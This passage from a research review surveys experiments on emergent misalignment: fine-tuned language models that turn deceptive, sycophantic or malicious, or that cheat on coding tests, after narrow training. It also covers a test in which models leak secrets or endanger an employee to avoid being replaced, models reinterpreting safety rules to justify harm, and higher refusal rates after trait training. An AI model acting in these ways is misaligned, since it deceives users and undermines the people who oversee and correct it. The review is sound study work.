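| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
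| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The matched controls hardly changed, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the test prompts can explain these shifts. Gemma-4-31B's overall score barely moved, but its deception score rose substantially. Before training, 46 to 70 per cent of the models' answers on the deception items already counted as deceptive, so a shift of 0.43 from that range is a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

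Domingues and colleagues also put the original eight questions to all 104 models. The rate on those questions tracked the overall size of the change well (rank correlation 0.84) but did not reliably show which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, but their rate of discrimination shifted by 0.18. Those fine-tuned on a set of wrong mathematics answers also scored zero, but their rate of deception shifted by 0.31.

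The results for sycophancy bear directly on stance. Training on one set of sycophantic answers produced an average shift of 0.33, more than twice the shift from training on incorrect financial advice. On the original eight questions, the two scored almost the same, at 17 and 18 per cent. A developer who relied on those questions would not learn that the sycophancy training had done much more damage to the rest of the model's behaviour.

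Wang and colleagues had already found that the kind of misconduct depends on the training data. Their models trained on code more often mentioned privacy violations or a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. The EMERGE results let researchers compare these patterns of misconduct across many models.

Some of the shifts may be overstated. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its high misconduct score may come from incompetence. The misconduct scores cover only coherent answers, and the share of those also fell, by 27 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Each model was trained only once on each data set, so the ranking could change with another random seed.

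Susceptibility had no clear relationship with model size. The largest model in the benchmark has 70 billion weights, so this does not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose consistently affected models all had more than 200 billion. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and in 48 of its 64 layers the LoRA add-on did not modify the part that combines information from different tokens. This may be why the model showed no change, and a different fine-tuning method might affect it more.

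### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

Narrow good examples might make a model better in general, just as narrow bad ones can make it worse. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. One conversation calls for correcting an unsupported medical claim.

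They then replaced 5 per cent of the data in an ordinary run of reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the intended trait. The comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the ordinary data. On 53 tests that others had built for other purposes, the model trained with the conversations did better than the comparison model on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. Thirty gains and three losses were statistically significant. On the 16 tests drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, the average gain was 3.6 points.

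In a control similar to the one with honest requests for insecure code, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Training on the conversations was not enough to produce the gains without rewarding the traits.

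The closest counterpart to emergent misalignment is a run where the 5 per cent consisted only of health conversations. That model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, and most of the gains were significant. The table below shows four of the tests outside health. Its last column divides each gain by the room left for improvement, as EMERGE does for misconduct.

| Test (higher is better) | Ordinary data only | With health conversations | Share of remaining room |
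|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 17% |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 23% |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | 72% |

The gain on general misalignment was not statistically significant. The gain in coding is stronger evidence of generalisation, because medical conversations could hardly teach a model directly how to behave when a programming task has no honest solution. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that the training and the tests both involve the same underlying tendency towards honesty in the model.

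The model trained on all 12 fields also refused almost twice as often. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday chat. The extra refusals do not explain the main result, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that both models answered.

### Resistance to later harmful training

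Jagadeesh and colleagues then took the model trained on all 12 fields and fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. The table compares its losses with those of a model that had not been through reinforcement learning.

| Test | Loss without reinforcement learning | Loss after beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Clinicians' conversations (HealthBench Professional) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
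| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but in the trained model much less of the damage spread to other subjects. That would be valuable in a model that customers can fine-tune. However, the beneficial traits may not be responsible. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of it might entrench good behaviour whatever the topic. Giving the same harmful training to the model that had only the ordinary data would show whether the traits made the difference.

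They did use that fairer comparison for hostile prompts. Telling the models to give bad medical guidance lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336, less than half as much. Telling them to be careful and helpful raised both scores by about the same amount, so the trained model had not simply stopped following instructions.

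The OpenAI results show that good behaviour can spread from health to coding, but they don't show that a small supervised fine-tune on 200 polite corrections would have the same effect. The training that produced them made up 5 per cent of the data in a reinforcement learning run at a frontier laboratory. The model wrote its own answers and learned from scores based on detailed criteria, while the other 95 per cent of the data continued to train its general skills. A developer with 200 written conversations has neither the scored answers nor the other training data.

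### Smaller attempts with supervised examples

An experiment by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, comes much closer to that scale. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained to help with everything, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed harassment examples that also involved weapons, and illegal-act examples that also involved misinformation, so they could test those subjects separately.

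Del Pinal and colleagues trained models on safe answers that a larger model had written by criticising and revising unsafe ones according to a short set of principles. They used four such sets, based on consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (following moral rules), virtue ethics and subordination to human authority. Combining each set with each of two categories of request gave eight narrowly trained models. Across a broad range of harmful requests, even the worst of them had a rate of harmful answers about 56 percentage points lower than the starting model's, and all eight improved on the subjects left out of training.

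This spread may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. The test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The trained models may also refuse many harmless requests, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did after its past-tense training.

A second test gives better evidence that the models generalised from the content of the examples. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Training on consequentialist answers about harassment or crime made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about moral duty, and training on deontological answers did the opposite. A habit of refusing would not produce these opposite shifts. The evidence is weaker for the other two sets of principles, because the starting model already agreed with virtue ethics and the subordinate models did not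 defer to authority as clearly as expected.

### Whether good and bad stances spread equally easily

The effects of good and bad examples are hard to compare because most models already behave well before the fine-tune. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct advice, its misconduct score started near zero and stayed there, so the test could not have detected an improvement. Bad examples have far more room to change a well-behaved model. They also contain answers that the model would rarely give, so each one changes the weights more.

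Good examples work quickly when the model starts out bad. The 1,000 examples transformed a Mistral model that had been willing to help with almost anything. Insecure code had caused a GPT-4o model to misbehave, and Wang and colleagues reversed the misconduct with 35 training steps on secure code. The same number of steps on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But most of GPT-4o's original training was still in its weights, and restoring earlier behaviour may be easier than teaching a model something new.

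Training a model on one good trait can make it worse in other ways. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports on supervised fine-tuning for a wide range of traits in three models. Among the harmless traits, cooperation had the strongest harmful side effect, making all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. It also made them more punitive. Training for deontological ethics increased self-preservation, and training for virtue ethics increased spitefulness. These results contrast with those for the safer Mistral models, whose training answers applied the same ethical theories specifically to harmful requests. A developer who wants a cooperative assistant may therefore need to include examples in which it cooperates with the user but declines to do harm.

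The spillover between two traits often ran mainly in one direction. For instance, training for spitefulness changed the models' style of reasoning far more than training for that style changed their spitefulness. Whether good or bad traits spill over more may therefore depend on which good trait and which bad one the experimenter compares.

For small supervised sets, there is currently stronger evidence that bad behaviour spreads than that good behaviour does. The evidence for bad behaviour comes from many models and subjects, usually with matched controls. The evidence for good behaviour comes from one small model with almost no safeguards and from a much larger programme of reinforcement learning. A fairer experiment would start with a model that corrects about half of users' false beliefs, so that it could change equally in either direction. One copy would be trained on 200 conversations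 in which the assistant corrects a false health belief, and another on the same conversations with answers that endorse it. Testing both copies on history, money and code would show which stance had generalised further.

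## Why the change spreads

A model answers questions about tax, colds and Napoleon with the same weights, so training on one subject can disturb its answers on all the others. That doesn't explain why the disturbance has a recognisable character, such as malice after insecure code or conservatism after country music. Researchers have proposed four explanations:

- Training selects a character, whose traits then show on every subject.
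- A general rule is easier to learn than a narrow one.
- The new behaviour attaches to parts of the input that all conversations share.
- The change follows similarities between prompts that the model had already formed before the fine-tune.

Several of these could be true at once, but they predict different results in some experiments.

### Selecting a character

Pretraining text has many authors, and a model predicts that text better if it tracks who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. For any training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, including in ways the example does not show.

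In the strictest version of this idea, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, which revises the probabilities of hypotheses in the light of evidence. For a character *c* and a set *D* of *n* examples, each with a prompt *x* and an answer *y*,

$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Suppose the odds are initially 49 to 1 that the speaker is a careful adviser rather than a careless one, and a careless adviser is 1.5 times as likely to give each bad answer. Twenty such answers multiply the odds of a careless adviser by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which raises the probability that the speaker is careless to 98.5 per cent. Weak evidence about the speaker therefore adds up quickly if it all supports the same conclusion. Gradient steps do not literally carry out this calculation, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version too strong for the evidence.

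Persona selection explains why training on insecure code did little harm when the users in the examples had asked for it, and why the model trained on outdated bird names gave 38 as the number of US states.

Other results fit less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes contradicts correct sums. When Marks and colleagues asked it whether 3 + 5 = 8, it contradicted the sum just after confirming it in its written reasoning, which hardly any human author would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried and failed to combine contradictory beliefs about the Assistant. They may be right, but the theory is hard to refute because odd answers can be attributed to a badly played character.

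The Assistant's traits can also affect text that the model is not writing as the Assistant. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin toss. Heads would lead to a harmless probability problem and tails to a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In many variants of this test, the pretrained model behind it usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so training had evidently changed how the model wrote the user's words as well as the Assistant's.

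### Finding the character inside the model

A token's activations *h* at one layer of Qwen2.5-14B are a list of 5,120 numbers, which marks a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. To find a direction for a trait, researchers usually average the activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that do not:

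$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

They can then add the direction to the activations, which is steering, or remove the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha \hat{v}, \qquad h_{\text{removed}} = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Here *v̂* is *v* rescaled to length one, and α sets the strength. For example, if *h* is (3, 1) and *v̂* is (0.6, 0.8), adding the direction with strength 2 gives (4.2, 2.6). The part of *h* along the direction is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so removing it subtracts 2.6*v̂* = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). If the later layers use this direction to produce the trait, adding it should strengthen the trait and removing it should weaken it.

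Chen and colleagues (2025) used the term "persona vectors" for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. According to Marks and colleagues, adding a vector produced the matching behaviour, and fine-tuning, system prompts and examples in the prompt all shifted activations along the same vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds, across 17 saved stages of the open model OLMo-3 7B, that such vectors appear early in pretraining and stay stable. The vectors therefore exist long before any fine-tune, as persona selection requires.

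Wang and colleagues looked for the change in GPT-4o without naming a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, and steered the model with each one. The feature that most strongly controlled misconduct responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. It also became more active after only 300 bad examples.

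Several other features on their final list of ten relate to sarcasm. Training on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misconduct matched that of any single feature. If training selects characters, it seems to select a blend of them, which would also explain why Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misconduct misbehaved in such different ways.

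A more demanding test removes the character while the model is learning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B process identical answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only how the speaker was described. Nadaf extracted four directions this way for each of four subjects. The sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

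Nadaf then removed the shared directions throughout a harmful fine-tune, and none of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent after the same training without the removal. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect, and adding the shared directions to the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more misconduct than keeping it to one, much as bad advice on four subjects would tell a reader more about an adviser's character than the same amount on one.

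However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples. The experiment shows that the model needed these directions to learn from the bad data, but it doesn't show that they cause the spread separately from the narrow behaviour.

### Why a general rule may be easier to learn

Examples of bad medical advice fit the rule "give bad advice" and the rule "give bad advice about medicine". The narrow rule needs an extra condition. If training adds a direction *v̂* to the activations, the change for a prompt *x* is

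$$h' = h + g(x)\,\hat{v}$$

The general rule gives *g*(*x*) the same value for every prompt, while the narrow rule gives it that value for medical prompts and zero for all others. Every training prompt is medical, so both rules give the same loss, and learning to distinguish medical prompts from others would not lower it.

According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026), training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the loss a lot, and stable if small disturbances to the weights do not undo it. A model can learn the narrow rule if the experimenter adds a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere, but ordinary training does not push the model towards it.

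This explanation also predicts that different kinds of bad advice should produce much the same internal change. Researchers compare the directions of two such changes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similarities mostly above 0.8 between models trained on different harmful data sets. They could also use a direction from one model to suppress misconduct in another.

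*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* extends the comparison to attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport, shared three of their five most influential heads. The experimenters replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output. Misconduct fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical version, from 50.7 to 12.5 in the financial one and from 41.7 to 11.1 in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers made much less difference. The final test used only nine prompts, so the sizes of these drops are rough estimates.

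Models trained on data without any human characters can show a similar spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* describes artificial worlds in which the "subjects" and "tasks" are statistical patterns. Training on bad answers in one subject raised the share of bad answers on the trained task to between 84 and 93 per cent in all five subjects, including one that barely resembled the first. A single direction could produce the behaviour and partly reverse it. The model may have learned some abstract equivalent of a bad speaker, but nothing like a villain from fiction can explain this result.

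The evidence for one shared direction is weaker outside bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training sets in a different format but with the same content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into the output of a small program. The versions in code format caused about half as much misconduct on average. The table shows how similar the directions from differently trained models were.

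| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

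When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misconduct increased. The earlier agreement between directions may have arisen partly because all the training sets consisted of people asking for advice. The result for aesthetic tastes also suggests this, because the direction for liking out-of-tune recorder solos, which is harmless, closely matched the direction for dangerous medical advice.

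Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained on insecure code learned the narrow skill before they showed broad misconduct, and most never became consistently misaligned. That order is also hard to explain if the general rule is always easier to learn, because broad misconduct should then appear at least as early as the skill. A general rule about conduct may be easier to learn from bad advice than from code.

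### Inputs that every conversation shares

Before a model processes a conversation, software turns it into one text with fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The markers that open the assistant's turn come just before the first word of the reply and are the same whether the conversation is about colds or tax. In the toy model of the phrase "I heard that", training raised a general tendency *b* that applied to every prompt. The chat markers are a plausible physical basis for such a tendency. If training ties a behaviour to the activations at these markers, the behaviour can appear in any chat.

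The best evidence comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small open models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming users' wrong solutions and cheating on coding tests. For each behaviour, they trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, 120 copies in all. They measured narrowness as the behaviour's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. For instance, a Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of replies with that prompt and 39.4 per cent with others, a narrowness of 16.6 points.

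To find out which tokens carried a behaviour, Zhao and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model but restored the original model's activations at chosen positions in one layer. In models that mentioned goblins only under their training prompt, restoring the activations at the system prompt greatly reduced the mentions, while restoring them at the assistant's markers had little effect. In the broadly changed "helpful assistant" model, the opposite happened. Across the goblin and cheating models, the more broadly the behaviour spread, the more it depended on the shared assistant markers.

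The markers are the last tokens before the reply, so they also collect information from the whole prompt. Restoring their activations could therefore weaken a behaviour even if the model stores it elsewhere. The contrast between narrow and broad models makes this less likely to be the full explanation. A cleaner test would vary the markers at random during training and measure whether the behaviour still spread as far.

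Zhao and colleagues interpret the markers as the place where a default character influences all conversations. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from their usual state. Behaviours learned under prompts that moved the activations further stayed narrower, and the correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. They then almost eliminated the distance for a "playful mentor" prompt by training a model to answer 8,000 web texts under that prompt as it would without it. When they taught this model to cheat on coding tests under the same prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5. For sycophancy it fell from 26.0 to 5.6, but for goblins only from 61.9 to 51.3.

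On this reading, shared inputs and persona selection describe the same process at different levels of detail. But neither the markers nor the system prompt can explain why the change is larger on some topics than on others. Graham and colleagues asked their country-music model every question in the same chat format, yet its answers shifted far more on criminal justice than on leisure.

### Similarities formed before training

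Training on one prompt should affect another more if the model already represents the two in similar ways, because a change to the weights has similar effects on similar activations. Li and colleagues tested this in 12 combinations of six open models and four harmful data sets. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 prompts from real users lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 in the original models, so the nearer prompts had not already been drawing worse answers.

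A single answer is less predictable than that figure suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise, and reported the layer with the best correlation. With the advice data sets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for a bad answer. With the insecure-code data, nearness and open-endedness were not strongly linked, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole pattern.

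Zhang and colleagues used only activations from before the fine-tune to predict the score on each question afterwards. Their statistical models explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in scores on 320 questions about harm and 1,414 ordinary ones. They also found that, at the middle layer, the overlap between a test prompt and the training prompts explained 84 per cent of the variation in how similarly their activations shifted, while overlap with random directions explained 3 per cent. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26 per cent.

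Li and colleagues regard their results as evidence against persona selection. When they told a model to act as an evil character, its misconduct was unrelated to how far a prompt was from the training examples, but after fine-tuning the two were related. This rules out a complete switch of character, but Marks and colleagues describe persona selection as a change in the probabilities of many traits. A partial shift towards an evil character might appear mostly on prompts that resemble the training examples.

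Similarity can explain only where a change appears, not why insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis instead of, say, carelessness with dates. The music results also fit this explanation poorly, although the model's activations may group topics differently from a human reader. Measuring the distances between topics in the original GPT-4.1 would help, but outsiders have no access to its activations.

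### Where the explanations disagree

The table gives the most natural prediction of each explanation for five tests. A supporter could adjust some of them afterwards.

| Test | Persona selection | Easier general rule | Shared inputs | Prior similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that users request for an honest reason | Little spread | Little spread, since obeying requests is also a simple rule | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Little spread on standard questions |
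| The same bad content rewritten as code | Similar spread | Similar spread | Similar spread | Less spread to ordinary questions | About half as much misconduct |
| Timing of the narrow skill and the wider misconduct | Together | Together, or misconduct first | Together | No clear prediction | Narrow skill first, for insecure code |
| Original activations restored at the assistant's markers | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Behaviour weakens | No clear prediction | Weakens most in broadly changed models |
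| Prompts on which answers change most | Those where the character would act differently | All that allow the behaviour | All chats about equally | Those nearest the training prompts | Nearest prompts for harmful data, political ones for country music |

The honest-request experiment is the best evidence that the meaning of the examples matters, and persona selection explains why most clearly. The format experiment is the best evidence against a single direction for all misconduct. Persona selection is consistent with that result if bad advice inside a program is weaker evidence about the speaker, but nobody has shown this independently.

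Much of the most striking evidence fits every explanation. Any fine-tune that changes a model's answers must change its activations, so the average difference in activations between good and bad answers will usually give a direction that has some effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows that adding such directions to a model can cause broad misconduct without changing its weights. The effect is greatest at moderate strength, and at higher strengths the text becomes incoherent. This shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, but doesn't explain why training on narrow data moves the model along it.

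In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models on unsafe advice while changing only three neighbouring layers at a time. For the same rate of unsafe answers on the training subject, changes to early layers generally spread further than changes to late ones. Steering in Qwen2.5-14B worked best in the middle layers, and its spread showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where steering best controls a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to how far training will spread it.

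Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between the stances. In the same experiments, sycophancy spread about equally whichever layers the researchers trained, so an explanation that works for dangerous advice may be wrong for sycophancy.

### How well anyone can forecast a spillover

Mukherjee and colleagues also offer the most precise forecast. They trained five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe or sycophantic advice and varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For any pair of subjects, the rates of the behaviour on the training subject and on the other subject followed nearly the same line in all the models, after a transformation:

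$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. With the invented values *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions would also give them to 31 per cent of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate were 84 per cent, the forecast for home repairs would be 62 per cent.

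The line was tested by fitting it without one model and then predicting that model's results. The median forecast explained 67 per cent of the variation for unsafe advice and 94 per cent for sycophancy. Some forecasts were much worse. After training on extreme-sports advice, OLMo-3 had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. For sycophancy, the line was close to equality, so a model that learned to flatter users about legal questions flattered them about as often on finance and sport.

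This forecast can only be made after training, because it requires the new model's rate on its own training subject. It also requires several earlier fine-tunes to fit the line. It can save a developer some testing on subjects already studied, but it cannot identify an unsuspected side effect, such as a political slant from training on office advice.

Nadaf used the first gradient step to predict how far training would move a model towards misaligned answers. The predicted and actual movement correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 across groups of prompts, as late as step 375. Most of this correlation reflected how easily each prompt's answers move under any training. The first step on insecure code pushed slightly harder towards misconduct than the first step on the same code for an educational purpose, but a step on harmless chat pushed harder than either measure of intent would suggest. After training,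 the educational models gave misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure-code models (4.5 to 8.0 per cent against 1.8 to 5.2 per cent).

The distance measures work before training, well enough to rank prompts or system prompts by risk. They cannot predict the size of the effect, and Zhao and colleagues warn against using theirs that way. To use these measures, the experimenter must also know which behaviour to look for. Persona selection is more useful for guessing that behaviour, but the guesses depend on who makes them. Terry's guess about sports teams, for instance, was not clearly right. In Ye and colleagues' trials, a leading language model that read the training data guessed better than human researchers.

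The developer of the 200 health conversations could combine these methods. A language model could list the characters the conversations suggest, such as a patient doctor or someone who habitually contradicts people, and describe how each would behave on other subjects. With an open model, the developer could then measure how far questions about Napoleon, tax and poetry lie from the health prompts and rank the subjects by expected shift before training. Almost all the evidence for such rankings comes from harmful advice, insecure code and sycophancy, so they might not hold for a polite stance.

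## How reasons in the data steer what the model learns

The 200 health conversations are consistent with many rules, partly because they show what the assistant does but not why. A developer who includes the reason in the data may therefore be able to choose how the stance generalises.

The developer can write the reasoning into the example answers, or can first train the model on articles, memos and stories that describe how it behaves and why. Training on such texts is called synthetic document fine-tuning, or midtraining when it comes between pretraining and the example conversations.

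The Bayesian version of persona selection gives a rough idea of how much documents could affect what the model learns. If two motives, *a* and *b*, fit every example equally well, the examples leave the odds between them unchanged. Documents that had already moved the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of *a* would then determine which motive the model favours. But 20 examples that each fit *b* 1.5 times better would turn those odds into about 370 to 1 against *a*. Documents should therefore work best when the examples are ambiguous, and a few examples that favour another motive should undo their effect.

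### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested the ambiguous case with opinions about cheese. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. They wrote two for an assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributed the preference to a liking for affordable, accessible things, and the other to a liking for American things. They generated a varied set of documents about each spec and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

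The copy given the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the copy given the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations were identical, so the difference in how the copies generalised must come from the documents.

However, reading about a pro-American assistant might make a model more pro-American whatever it learns next, or it might change what the model learns from the cheese conversations. Only the second would be steering the fine-tune. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalised less well than models trained on both, which suggests that the two kinds of data worked together.

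Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this on six models with an interaction score. If *T* is the strength of a trait, such as the share of pro-American answers, the score is

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's answers are pro-American with neither kind of training, 45 per cent with the cheese training alone, 50 per cent with the document training alone and 70 per cent with both. The separate effects add up to 15 points, but the pro-American share rises by 30 points with both, so the interaction is +15 points, or 0.15.

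| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve scores are clearly above zero, Gemma's for America is marginal, and the other five could be due to chance. Only Granite shows a clear interaction for both values. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral-Nemo, the American documents produced more pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues had to rebuild some of the data and scoring, and they trained each version once, while the original result averages four runs. Even so, their replication suggests that documents can steer a fine-tune in this way but often don't.

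### A harder test than cheese

Li and colleagues also tried the method on serious misconduct. In their test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by, for example, leaking secrets or endangering an employee. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and that draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were single exchanges, without email or tools, in which the assistant followed the spec.

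The table gives the percentage of test runs with misconduct. The figures in brackets are Baines and colleagues' own measurements of the models that the original team released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68 (67) | 54 (51) |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48 (48) | 14 (14) |
| Documents, then conversations with written reasoning | 5 (3) | 7 (11) |

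In Qwen2.5, the documents accounted for most of the drop in misconduct. In Qwen3, conversations that included reasoning had already removed most of it, and by the later measurements the documents removed only about three points more. Reasons in the answers and reasons in documents may be partly interchangeable. Li and colleagues found another sign of this in both models, where documents followed by conversations without written reasoning still did better than conversations with reasoning alone.

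They then varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, with and without first training on 41 million tokens of documents. The models trained on documents misbehaved less at every size. Without documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many conversations to do as well. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many if the conversations lacked reasoning and ten times as many if they had it.

The advantage disappeared at the top of the range for Qwen3 trained on conversations with reasoning. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving at that point, so the test could no longer measure a difference between them. Li and colleagues suggest that the method might not add much to very heavy training in reasoning, and that a harder test would be needed to find out. The curve is based on one training run at each size.

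The savings also leave out the work of producing the documents. If conversations averaged 500 tokens, 80,000 of them would total 40 million tokens, about as much text as the documents. Documents save a lot of effort when good conversations are scarce or expensive to check, but much less when a language model can write both.

### Explained values or more rules

To test whether explaining the rules in a spec matters, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many detailed subrules. The third was as long as the second, so length could not account for a difference between them.

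Adding subrules or explanations to the bare rules reduced misconduct. The two additions differed most clearly in their effect on what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

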